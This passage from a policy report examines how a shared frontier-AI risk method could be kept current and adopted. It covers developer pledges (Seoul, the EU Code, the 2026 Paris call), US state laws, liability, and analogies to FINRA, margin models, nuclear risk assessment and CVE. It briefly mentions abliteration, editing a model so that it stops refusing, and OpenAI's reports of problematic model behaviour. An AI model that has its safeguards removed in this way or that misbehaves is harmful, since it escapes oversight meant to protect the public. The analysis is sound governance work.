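| Developers | Anthropic's own framework, nine versions since September 2023 | Under five months on average | About 2 times |
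| Formal standards organizations | ISO's regular review of a standard | Usually five years | About 33,000 times |
| Government institutes | CAISI's misuse guidelines, two drafts | Six months | About 3 times |
| Government institutes | The EU's Code of Practice, planned reviews | Two years at most | 64 times |
| Independent researchers | METR's task suite, revised in January and November 2026 | About ten months | About 6 times |

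Nobody should read the figure for ISO as a prediction about AI, but a test would be useless long before its first regular review.

Anthropic's record is weak evidence of how fast developers could act together, because Anthropic never needed a rival's consent. CAISI's two drafts came out before its purpose changed. METR's record is the most relevant to replacing tests, and even METR went more than six months without a reliable way to measure the strongest models. The EU's two years look much less slow for thresholds than for tests. A public body could use that time to hear objections and explain its decision, as long as someone else could replace the tests in the meantime.

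## Why would developers adopt a method they do not control?

A custodian could revise its tests every quarter and still do nothing for safety if developers ignored the results. Developers can support a method in three ways, which require very different levels of commitment. Signing means agreeing to a text. Publishing means releasing a framework or report of the kind the text calls for. Substantive adoption means that the method's result can change a training run or a release date.

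Outsiders can check the first two easily but rarely see the third. For example, SecurityWeek's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misalignment, along with six reports of problematic behaviour by its models. Such reports describe what a model did, but they don't by themselves show that the findings changed a release.

### Three pledges and what followed

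| | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Paris call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that signed | 16 at the summit, 20 by early 2025 | About two dozen by August 2025 | 9 or 10, depending on the official list |
| Large US developers among them | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI; xAI for the safety chapter only | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
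| Notable absences | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Meta, all Chinese developers | Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI, all Chinese developers |
| Who chooses the risk method | Each developer | Each developer, within the Code's requirements | Nobody yet |

At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

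Stelling and colleagues found twelve published frameworks in 2025, so eight of the 20 signatories had not kept even the promise to publish. The deadline had passed with little ceremony. France had turned the Paris summit towards innovation and investment, and participants presented the companies' frameworks in hotels around the city, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*

Many of the companies that did publish had no documented way to check that their staff followed the framework. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Stelling and colleagues add that some companies weakened their commitments between versions without clear justification. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for actions as important as pausing development.

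Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pause pledge is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text. The company could point out that the text let each signatory choose its own thresholds, but this also means that signing it never committed Anthropic to very much.

The EU Code is backed by law, so companies weighed it more carefully. Meta's Joel Kaplan said that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Google signed, but warned that slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. Risk assessment was not the obstacle for xAI, at least, which signed only the safety chapter and complained that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules overreached.

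It is harder to tell what signatories of the Code did next, because they have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when this would help to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office may know whether the Code has delayed a release, but the public generally does not.

### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, many of them by video. The resulting declaration commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository, which could include testing tools and risk assessments. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the Seoul commitments as part of the groundwork.

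This is close to a promise of a shared method, but the declaration names no custodian and sets no deadline. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the declaration also has no shared risk limits, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power.

Developers accepted one fairly concrete duty, to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They made a weaker promise to support outside evaluation where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a developer could sign without changing anything it does.

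The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI. The declaration was still open to new signatures, which may explain the added governments but not the missing company. The texts also differ, as only the Dutch version lists verification among the urgent priorities.

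The United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. The lists don't give reasons for any absence. BetaKit questions how effective the pledge can be without the two countries that lead in AI, and says it is unclear how anyone will enforce it. One month later, it was too early to judge what the signatories had done.

Meta's choices suggest that control matters to it. It signed the Seoul commitments, under which each company would write its own framework, and the White House Accord, which Zuckerberg had drafted. It refused the Code, which independent experts wrote. Google's choices are harder to explain this way, because it accepted the Code and then stayed out of a much looser declaration.

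### What a developer can gain

Market access is the strongest incentive, provided that it depends on using the method. A developer that sells in Europe has to comply with the AI Act, but Meta can refuse to sign the Code of Practice and keep selling there because the Act accepts other proof of compliance. A regulator that wanted every developer to use one method would have to require it or make the alternatives considerably more difficult.

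Procurement works similarly on a smaller scale. A government or a large bank could require every company bidding for a contract to supply an assessment under the shared method. This would affect only developers that wanted the contract, and it would cover only the models they offered, not those they kept for their own research.

Insurers need comparable estimates to set prices, so they could also reward adoption with lower premiums or higher coverage limits. But some have begun to exclude AI from ordinary liability policies, and none could cover an unlimited catastrophe. These rewards would therefore apply more to moderate losses than to the catastrophic ones the method is mainly about.

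A reputation for safety helps developers hire. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says that after a few recruits do this, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. thezvi likes the effect but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. Recruits are also more likely to notice a signature or a published report than a lenient counting rule.

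A company that joins early may get a say in the drafting. The Paris call says that the common framework will build on existing ones, so signatories such as Anthropic and OpenAI can offer their own as a starting point. That could persuade a reluctant developer to take part, but the custodian would be giving that developer influence over the method in return.

### What California and New York require

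California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, set thresholds, apply safeguards and use outside evaluators. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

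The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a specified kind. It doesn't say how to estimate that risk, so developers with different counting rules could all comply by describing what they did.

New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law omits this ban and closely follows California's. However, it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

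California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including breaches of the developer's own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a breach. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a developer to promise little and keep the wording vague, but a shared method needs substantial and precise commitments.

SB 53 could put some pressure on developers to adopt a shared method, because it requires them to explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. If the method became one of these, each developer would have to address it publicly, but could still say it had adapted the method to suit itself.

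### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic, like OpenAI, keeps a separate document for legal compliance. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to cover SB 53 and other legal requirements. The company said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and express its view of best practice, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it. thezvi takes a harsher view, saying that Anthropic will make one submission for the law and another "for real".

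The company's explanation is reasonable but limited. A voluntary policy can change as researchers learn more, while a legal document needs to be stable enough for a regulator to enforce. The compliance framework is broader in at least one respect, because it covers cyber attacks, which have no separate entry in the voluntary policy's table of thresholds.

But the arrangement gave Anthropic more freedom to weaken its commitments. It dropped its pause pledge from the voluntary policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect. If that policy had been its framework under the law, the company would have had to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic gave its reasons voluntarily.

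A company adopts a method only nominally when it completes the paperwork but makes its decisions by other means. Two documents are not enough to prove this. A record of which assessment the executives had in front of them when they approved a release would be better evidence, and a custodian could ask for it.

### Can negligence law give a voluntary method force?

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that negligence law already gives voluntary AI standards legal force in the United States. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers harm as a result, and American courts often look to customs and standards when they decide what reasonable care requires. However, a company cannot excuse its carelessness by showing that the rest of its industry is equally careless.

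In the classic case, decided in 1932, two tugs had lost the barges they were towing in a storm. Neither had a working radio receiver to pick up the weather warnings. Most tugs had no receiver, but the court still found the owner at fault because a receiver cost very little compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, a court might treat a shared method as evidence of reasonable practice even if most developers ignored it.

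A risk estimate would make it easier to compare a safeguard's cost with the losses it would prevent. Suppose the method gave a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a $10 billion disaster, which is an expected loss of $10 million a year. If a safeguard costing $2 million a year would halve that chance, it would save an expected $5 million a year, and a developer that refused to buy it would have trouble calling its decision reasonable.

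The same estimate could discourage adoption, since it would give an injured person's lawyer proof of what the developer knew. A developer that expected to ignore the results would be safer not calculating them. Kierans and colleagues argue that good documentation lowers liability for responsible companies, and cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed this for nuclear operators. But nuclear operators work under licences and close inspection, so the benefit may be smaller for AI developers.

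A court may treat a voluntary method as evidence but doesn't have to follow it, and could still find a developer that used it negligent. The injured person must also show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, which is difficult if a criminal combined the model with other tools. The largest disasters could cost more than a developer owns, and any judgment would come years too late to prevent them. "Potential legal weight", another phrase in *Catastrophic Liability*, is therefore more accurate than "legal force".

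A legislature could strengthen the incentive by limiting the liability of developers that adopt the method. Kierans and colleagues suggest federal certification on the model of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped American nuclear operators' liability for accidents. They acknowledge that a cap does not reduce the harm itself. Amodei takes the opposite view on AI laws, saying that obeying them should not protect a company that fails to take reasonable care. His position is safer while no method has a track record. If certification brought a liability cap, a developer would have much more to gain from a lenient custodian, and victims or taxpayers would pay for the custodian's mistakes.

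### What adoption costs

Delay is usually the largest drawback for developers. A developer that holds back a model for two months loses sales and may lose customers to a rival that did not use the method. A useful assessment may also disclose how a developer trained its model or how its safeguards work, information that competitors or attackers would want.

Running the assessment also takes staff and computing power. From January 2027 a large developer will have to meet requirements in California, New York and the European Union. Adopting the shared method could save the developer money if all three accepted a report made under it. Otherwise, the report would be a fourth piece of work on much the same subject.

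In an invented example, adopting the method saves a developer $10 million in expected liability, and running it costs $5 million. A delay would cost $200 million. The developer puts the chance of a delay at 10% with an outside custodian and 2% with a custodian it can influence.

| $ million | Outside custodian | Custodian the developer influences |
|---|---|---|
| Liability saved | +10 | +10 |
| Running cost | −5 | −5 |
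| Expected cost of delay | −20 | −4 |
| Net value | −15: refuse | +1: adopt |
| Net value if adoption also brings market access worth $100 million | +85: adopt | +101: adopt |

Without market access, the developer will accept at most a 2.5% chance of delay. High voluntary adoption may therefore mean that the method constrains developers little. If ten companies signed up within a month, the custodian should ask which of their past releases the method would have delayed.

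Even a strict method might not delay any of a developer's releases if its models were very safe, since the chance of delay could be only, say, 2%. To check whether the models are safe or the method is lax, the custodian could apply the method to a few past models that most experts considered risky. If they all passed, the companies' enthusiasm for the method would be less reassuring.

The developer will adopt either method to get market access, but the one whose custodian it can influence is still worth $16 million more to it. It would rationally spend up to that amount on gaining influence. A government that makes a method compulsory therefore ensures adoption but does not change the developer's incentive to capture the custodian.

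The developer would also lose fewer customers during a delay if every competitor used the outside custodian's method. If that brought the cost of a delay below $50 million, the developer would adopt the method even without the promise of market access. Each company might therefore refuse to go first but accept a rule that bound them all.

The calculation also leaves out the benefits to people other than the developer. If the delay prevented a disaster, those people would receive most of the benefit, which is the main reason not to leave adoption entirely to developers.

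### Open-weight developers

A developer that publishes its weights has more to lose from a strict assessment than a closed developer, which can widen access as evidence accumulates. The open developer can't recall the weights once it has published them. If the risk comes from changes that other people can make to the model, an assessment meant to delay release could end up preventing it permanently.

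Liability probably gives a developer of open models less reason to adopt the method than it gives a developer of closed ones. If someone removes an open model's safeguards and uses the model in a crime, the developer can argue that those later acts caused the harm. Market access is also a weaker incentive. The AI Act's exemptions for open models don't extend to those with systemic risk, but a developer can decline to offer a model in the EU, and copies can still circulate there. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for instance, withheld rights to the multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU.

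The Paris call uses mild language about people who remove a model's safeguards. Developers "acknowledge" the risk, including from abliteration (editing a model so that it stops refusing requests), and recognize the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open models. Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which both publish model weights, could sign that without cancelling a release.

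Hosting platforms may have more leverage than the declaration does. Hugging Face, the best-known host of open models, also signed it and could require an assessment under a shared method before listing a very capable model. A developer might then move to another platform, but it would reach fewer users.

### Chinese developers

Three Chinese companies, Zhipu (now Z.AI), MiniMax and 01.AI, eventually signed the Seoul commitments. EPC's *The Paris Summit* notes that China's government attended the summit but abstained. None of the three companies is among the twelve whose frameworks SaferAI scored. Z.AI still had no published framework more than a year after the Seoul deadline, although it later helped Concordia AI write one for open-weight models. This is only one case, but Z.AI seems to have engaged more with the framework it helped write than with the commitments it made abroad.

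Most of the incentives are weaker for Chinese companies. They answer first to Chinese regulators, damages awarded by an American court would be hard to collect from a company with few assets in the United States, and American procurement is largely closed to them. They would also hesitate to send details of their models to an American custodian.

Foreign sales are the most likely reason for a Chinese developer to adopt the method. A Chinese developer that wants European business customers has to comply with the AI Act, and a bank in Singapore or Brazil could ask the developer for the same assessment it asks OpenAI for. The developer would have more reason to agree if Chinese experts had helped write the method and a laboratory in China could run the tests.

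## What happened to shared risk methods in other industries?

Stockbrokers, banks, nuclear operators and software companies all use rules or methods that no single company controls. Some have lasted for decades, long enough for their owners to have problems after everyone had adopted them.

| | FINRA rulebook | Standard Initial Margin Model | Nuclear risk-assessment standard | CVSS and CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
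| Owner | FINRA, a private regulator | ISDA, a trade association | Two engineering societies | FIRST, a non-profit, owns CVSS; MITRE, a non-profit contractor, runs CVE |
| Who pays | Brokerage firms | Financial firms, through ISDA | Experts' employers and buyers of the text | FIRST's members; the US government |
| Who approves changes | FINRA's board, then usually a federal agency | An ISDA committee, with supervisors' approval in some places | A consensus committee and the societies' boards | FIRST for the score; the CVE board for the list's rules |
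| How often it changes | Many times a year | Twice a year since 2025 | New editions in 2022 and 2024, after one in 2013 | CVSS in 2005, 2007, 2015, 2019 and 2023; CVE every day |
| Who must use it | US brokers that deal with the public | Nobody, but trading partners need to agree on a figure | Nobody, but newer US reactors need this kind of assessment | Nobody in general, though some contracts and industry rules refer to it |

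### FINRA: private rules under a federal supervisor

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for roughly 3,200 brokerage firms, whose fees pay for its work. The rules cover, for example, what brokers may tell clients and what records they must keep. Hassabis modeled his proposed AI standards body on FINRA.

FINRA's staff draft a rule, discuss it with advisory committees and take it to the board. FINRA then files the rule with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA, and the SEC publishes it for comment. According to FINRA, the SEC generally has up to 240 days from publication to approve or reject it. According to FINRA's *Rulemaking Process*, a proposal that changes significantly because of the comments may go back to the committees and the board, and the SEC may publish it again. Approved rules often take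 effect about a month after FINRA announces them.

Minor changes can be much quicker. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a member firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. In June 2025 FINRA filed a rule that delays certain expulsions and labelled it "non-controversial", which put it into effect as soon as the SEC received it, according to an SEC (2025) notice. The SEC can suspend a fast-track rule within 60 days, which limits the harm if FINRA uses the label too freely.

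Contested changes take longer. In March 2026, FINRA agreed to give the SEC until 30 April to act on another proposal, and the SEC then opened formal proceedings instead of deciding, according to an SEC (2026) order. Many changes to the rulebook are more routine. At its first meeting of 2026, FINRA's board approved five proposals, including shorter waits for people retaking a qualifying exam, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Board of Governors Approves Five Rule Proposals Under Rule Modernization Initiative* (2026).

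A custodian of the AI risk method could use the same two speeds, though the slow one would take too long to replace a test. At the four-month doubling time used earlier, the length of tasks that models can do would roughly quadruple in 240 days.

FINRA's independence is in dispute. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, collects the main complaints. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of putting the firms that fund it ahead of investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 qualified.

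SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some incentive to find bad brokers. A regulator can also take time to start using a new power. None of this evidence would pass Carpenter and Moss's test for capture either, because it doesn't show that brokerage firms caused the leniency. Bennett's complaint is the most worrying, because he had seen the enforcement work from the inside.

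FINRA already has one of the usual protections, by-laws that give public members more board seats than industry members. FINRA (2016) also proposed expanding the council that hears disciplinary appeals to 15 members, with a non-industry majority. The criticism has continued. A majority of outsiders can stop the industry from outvoting them, but the staff still decide which cases to bring and what fines to seek.

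Two features of FINRA would help with frontier AI. Firms can't leave without giving up their business with the public, so they can't threaten to resign over a strict rule. A public agency also has to approve significant changes, which would stop a joint industry body from quietly loosening its own method.

The number of firms is a serious difference. FINRA can expel a brokerage and lose little fee income, but an AI body with only a few paying members could not. FINRA can also learn from a steady supply of customer complaints, trading records and arbitration cases, most of them about painful but limited losses, and it has never had to estimate the chance of a kind of disaster that has not yet happened.

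The SEC's role as supervisor would also be hard to copy. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations and oversee them. He cites a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration considered putting an AI body under the SEC, though the agency's staff know much more about securities than about biological weapons.

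### The margin model: shared parameters and private inputs

The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) represents banks and other firms that trade derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. If one party defaults, the other may lose money before it can replace the contract. Regulators therefore require many firms to exchange collateral, called initial margin, when they trade directly with each other. This margin should cover losses over ten days in 99% of cases.

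Firms may calculate initial margin with their own models if regulators approve the models. But two banks with different models would get different figures for the same contract. *Method and system for calculating and providing initial margin*, a patent text, gives this discrepancy as a reason for a common model that lets firms trace and resolve disputes. ISDA introduced its Standard Initial Margin Model (SIMM) in 2016.

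The model divides the work between its users and its owner. Each firm calculates its own sensitivities, meaning how much its contracts would gain or lose if a price or interest rate moved slightly. According to ISDA, all firms use the same risk weights, which represent how far each price or rate might move, and the same correlations between those movements.

Suppose a bank would lose $10,000 for every 0.01 percentage point rise in five-year interest rates. If the shared risk weight is 50 of those steps, the weighted loss is $500,000. The bank also holds a contract that would gain when ten-year rates rise, with a weighted value of $300,000. The two rates usually move together, so the gain offsets part of the loss. With a correlation of 0.9, and leaving out some refinements, the formula gives:

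margin = √(500,000² + 300,000² − 2 × 0.9 × 500,000 × 300,000) ≈ $265,000

If ISDA lowered the correlation to 0.8, the margin would rise to about $316,000 without any change in the bank's contracts. Both banks can see the correlation, so if their results differ, they know they are using different sensitivities.

Under governance rules that ISDA wrote in 2017, a forum of ISDA members that are subject to the margin rules recommends changes by consensus. A smaller executive committee makes the decisions, and ISDA's board oversees both. This is close to a pure case of industry ownership, but the banks have interests on both sides. Each would like to post less collateral, because collateral costs money, but each also relies on the collateral it receives. By contrast, a frontier developer that lowers its risk estimate avoids a delay, while other people bear most of the added risk.

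### How banks check the model

ISDA and its members back-test the model by comparing the margin it would have required with the losses that portfolios would have suffered. At 99% coverage, losses should exceed the margin in about 1 in 100 ten-day periods. If they exceed it much more often, the weights are too low.

The original schedule for SIMM, ISDA's initial margin model, allowed one recalibration a year. The model was criticized for its performance in 2020, according to *Why Isda ditched 'off-cycle' updates for Simm*. In late 2022, ISDA agreed to check for market stress every quarter and update the weights early if margins were materially and systemically too low. FOW (2023) calculated that this cut the longest possible gap between a market shock and a recalibration from 23 months to eight.

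ISDA used the new procedure almost immediately. Interest rates had swung sharply at the end of 2022 and losses had exceeded margins too often, so ISDA published new interest rate weights on 5 May 2023, which took effect on 15 July. Users disliked having to prepare for an unscheduled update, and regulators also wanted a predictable schedule. *ISDA SIMM to Move to Semiannual Calibration* (O'Malia, 2023) announced two scheduled updates a year from 2025, one covering every parameter and the other only the main risk weights. Each takes about seven and a half months, partly because firms have to validate the new version internally and some regulators require notice, so each update starts before the previous one has finished.

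European law then threatened the new twice-yearly schedule. ISDA published the first version under that schedule on 22 May 2025, to take effect on 12 July, which gave firms in the EU 51 days to apply for permission to use the model (O'Malia, 2025, *Get Ready to Submit EU ISDA SIMM Applications*). According to the consultancy iason (2026), the European Banking Authority validates the model centrally under the new EU system, while national authorities check how each firm uses it and have six months to decide on an application. If every recalibration needed a new decision, supervisors could still be considering one update when the next arrived.

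ISDA proposed separating recalibration from deeper model changes, so that only the deeper changes would need approval, according to FX Markets' *Isda pushes to ‘decouple’ Simm calibration from model changes*. The 2025 version's name, given as 2.7+2412 in Mondo Visione's *ISDA SIMM EU Regulatory Approval Requirements* (2025), reflects this split. The 2.7 identifies the model, and 2412 seems to mean calibration data up to December 2024.

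This is the case's most useful idea for a frontier method. A supervisor could give one-time approval to the procedure for replacing tests and updating default figures, then let the custodian follow it every quarter. The division between private inputs and shared parameters would also work, with developers reporting test results and the custodian supplying the counting rule and the defaults for figures such as the number of attackers.

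Back-testing would not work for catastrophes. In the earlier example, the tolerance was 0.2 successful attacks a year. If the true rate were the same, the chance of a year with no successful attack would be 82%. If the true rate were 0.6, three times the tolerance, the chance would still be 55%. The custodian could wait years before learning that its estimates were badly wrong, whereas banks have decades of daily prices to test against.

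Adoption was also easier for ISDA because two banks that trade with each other have to agree on a margin every day, and a common model saves them arguments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, by contrast, can each release an AI model without agreeing on how dangerous it is.

### Nuclear power: estimating accidents that rarely happen

Nuclear engineers face a problem much closer to that of frontier AI, because they must estimate the chance of accidents that almost never occur. They use probabilistic risk assessment, which splits an accident into steps, estimates the likelihood of each, and adds up the likelihoods of all the sequences that end in damage to the reactor core or a large release of radiation.

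Suppose a nuclear plant loses its outside power supply 0.03 times a year. It has two backup generators, each of which fails once in 50 attempts, and the crew fails to restore power in time one time in ten. If the generators fail independently, both fail once in 2,500 attempts, and this sequence damages the core about 1.2 times in a million years. But a single flood could disable both generators, and much of the skill in assessing risk lies in noticing such connections. If the risk of flooding meant that both failed once in 500 attempts, the estimate would be five times as high.

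The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) own the standard for probabilistic risk assessments of nuclear plants. Their joint committee draws on more than 200 professionals from four continents and holds open meetings, according to ASME/ANS's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024). Its rules call for a balance of interests, but in 2024 its two co-chairs and two vice co-chairs all worked for energy companies or reactor suppliers. One reseller charges $732 for the 401-page ASME text.

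The committee does several of a custodian's jobs. It posts corrections that take effect the same day and publishes interpretations of the text when users ask. Anyone who feels wronged by an interpretation may appeal. For urgent needs, the committee can issue a "case", an alternative rule that plants may use before the next edition, as it did for earthquakes in 2017.

The standard specifies what an assessment must contain but mostly lets engineers choose how to do it. Two plants can therefore use different techniques and still report the same quantity, the expected frequency of core damage.

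### Endorsement and peer review

A plant can't rely on the standard until the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts it. The NRC's guide, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), endorses the standard with exceptions and clarifications. For each item in the standard, NRC staff record either no objection or a problem and a proposed fix. Sandia National Laboratories publishes a searchable list of these positions.

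One clarification concerned the term "PRA upgrade", which matters because an upgrade needs a new peer review and ordinary maintenance does not. In 2020 the commission replaced the standard's definition with one from the owners of a common reactor type, and the societies adopted it in their 2022 edition. The industry therefore wrote the rule for when its own work needs a new peer review, although the regulator reviewed that rule in public and could have refused it.

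The guide is voluntary, and an operator may show in some other way that its assessment is good enough. Operators use the guide mostly because it saves them a long review by the regulator when they ask to change a plant's requirements. Operators of newer reactors have less choice, because they must keep a risk assessment and upgrade it every four years. The assessment must cover the kinds of accident for which an endorsed standard exists.

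Peer review lets the regulator save time. A team of experienced analysts compares the plant's assessment with the standard, questions its assumptions and, where the layout matters, walks through the plant to check that it matches the model. Reviewers may not judge work that they or their direct supervisors carried out or supervised. They record any shortcomings as findings, and the operator can ask an independent team to confirm that it has fixed them. If a finding stays open, the operator has to address how it affects any request it makes to the regulator.

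New techniques used to need their own regulatory review, which slowed them down. Greg Bowman, an NRC official, told the commission's advisory committee that a key purpose of the 2020 revision was to let peer reviewers approve them, according to a transcript from the commission. If a finding against a new technique is still open, a plant cannot use the technique unless the commission accepts it. A frontier AI method could adopt that rule almost unchanged for new ways of testing models.

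The weak point is the wait for endorsement. The commission issued versions of its guide in 2004, 2007, 2009 and 2020, according to NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)*. The 2020 version mainly endorsed the 2009 standard, although the societies had revised it in 2013, and also endorsed the earthquake case three years after the societies issued it. In March 2025 the staff were still planning to endorse the standard's 2022 edition, according to NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program*. The commission began a two-year trial of a similar guide for newer reactor designs in 2022. It reissued that guide in August 2026, still as a trial, according to Daeryun Law (2026).

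Nuclear plant operators and trade groups wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to delay its 2009 guide until plants had fully tried out the methods for fires and outside hazards, as the NRC's *Staff Response to Public Comments on DG-1.200* shows. That was a fair request for untested methods, but if the custodian of a frontier AI method waited for full trials, it would approve tests only after the models they were designed for had gone out of use.

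A more troubling gap is that the American standard assesses one reactor at a time, so it doesn't cover accidents at several reactors at once. In 2011 a tsunami flooded the backup power at Fukushima in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Fourteen years later the societies were still developing a standard for plants with several reactors.

The record of reactor accidents also gives some reason to distrust very small risk estimates that come from multiplying the probabilities of many steps. Five large power reactors have had severe meltdowns (one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and three at Fukushima) in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, compared with the American limit of one per 10,000. The comparison is rough, because the reactors had different designs and regulators and the three at Fukushima failed together.

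Nuclear engineers have plenty of data on the steps that lead to an accident, since pumps and generators fail often enough to count. An AI risk model would need figures such as the chance that a terrorist group gets past a particular safeguard. Unlike a flood, the group will look for weak points and change its behaviour when the safeguard changes.

Peer review would also be harder to organize for frontier AI than for nuclear power. The United States has more than 90 power reactors, and an operator in Georgia loses little by letting an engineer from Arizona read its risk assessment. An accident at one plant can bring new restrictions on all of them, so each operator has a reason to want the others reviewed properly. Only a few companies know how to train a frontier model, and they compete for the same customers, so they would want to keep each other's staff out.

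### CVSS and CVE: one owner for the score, another for the list

When someone finds a security flaw in software, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives it a unique number so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, owns CVSS and makes it available for free. The CVE program depends on a US government contract with MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for federal agencies.

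To score a flaw, an analyst answers set questions, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether the attacker needs a password and how much damage would follow. Under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a flaw scores 9.8 if an attacker can use it over the internet, without a password, to take complete control of a machine. If the attacker first needs access to the machine itself, the flaw scores 8.4.

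These scores describe severity. They don't include how many people use the software or how many attackers are interested, and FIRST warns users not to treat the basic score as a measure of risk. Many organizations fix flaws in order of score anyway. Journalists and customers could easily make a similar mistake with a frontier capability score and read it as the chance of a disaster. Analysts also answer the questions differently, so a software maker and the US government's database sometimes publish different scores for the same flaw.

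The list had much worse problems than the score. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its government funding would run out the next day. The website would stay up, but nobody would add new entries, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). MITRE's Yosry Barsoum expected a lapse to harm national databases, security tools, incident response and critical infrastructure. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which paid for the program, was facing deep budget and staff cuts.

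CISA extended the contract late that night after an industry outcry, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reports that the contract was worth $57.8 million and the extension would last 11 months, until March 2026. CISA would not say what would happen after that.

FIRST would still have owned its scoring system if the money had run out, but analysts would have had no common name for any new flaw they scored. Giving scoring and naming separate owners would not have protected the scoring work from a loss of funding for naming.

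Several groups began to prepare for another crisis. Members of the CVE board set up the non-profit CVE Foundation to give the list a more stable and independent home, according to Tenable's *MITRE CVE Program Funding Extended For One Year* (2025). The EU launched its own vulnerability database, and some companies reserved blocks of CVE numbers, according to daily.dev's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*.

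The second crisis did not happen. In January 2026 the board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March", and CISA told CSO that the program was fully funded. *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026) cites sources who said the funding appeared to have moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. That would be an improvement, but outsiders can't confirm it because even board members haven't seen the contract's details. One government also still pays for a list used worldwide.

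The custodian of a frontier AI risk method could fall into the same position if it relied on one government or one large donor, and it might get less help. People had used CVE daily for about 25 years, and they noticed the threat within hours and complained loudly. If only a handful of developers used a risk method a few times a year, far fewer people would defend it.

The CVE program is a better guide to how quickly a shared method can be updated. MITRE lets hundreds of software makers and other organizations assign CVE numbers to vulnerabilities themselves, so the list grows every day. The formula for scoring vulnerabilities, CVSS, changes much more slowly, and FIRST took eight years between versions 2 and 3. A frontier custodian could let many groups report new scenarios or incidents in a common format while keeping the counting rule stable.

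A shared method for assessing frontier AI risk could not tolerate mistakes as well as CVE does. The CVE program published more than 40,000 software flaws in 2024, and attackers are known to have used only a small share of them. If analysts underrate a flaw, they can correct the score, and most users will have come to little harm. But a frontier model whose risk was underrated may be on a million computers before anyone notices the error.

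### How far the comparisons go

| | Evidence about losses | Who is assessed | Pace of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Complaints, trades and disciplinary cases | About 3,200 firms | New products and sales practices each year |
| Margin model | Decades of daily prices | Many banks and funds | Markets can move in minutes, but prices are still prices |
| Nuclear standard | Many equipment failures, five severe meltdowns | More than 90 US reactors | Plants run for decades |
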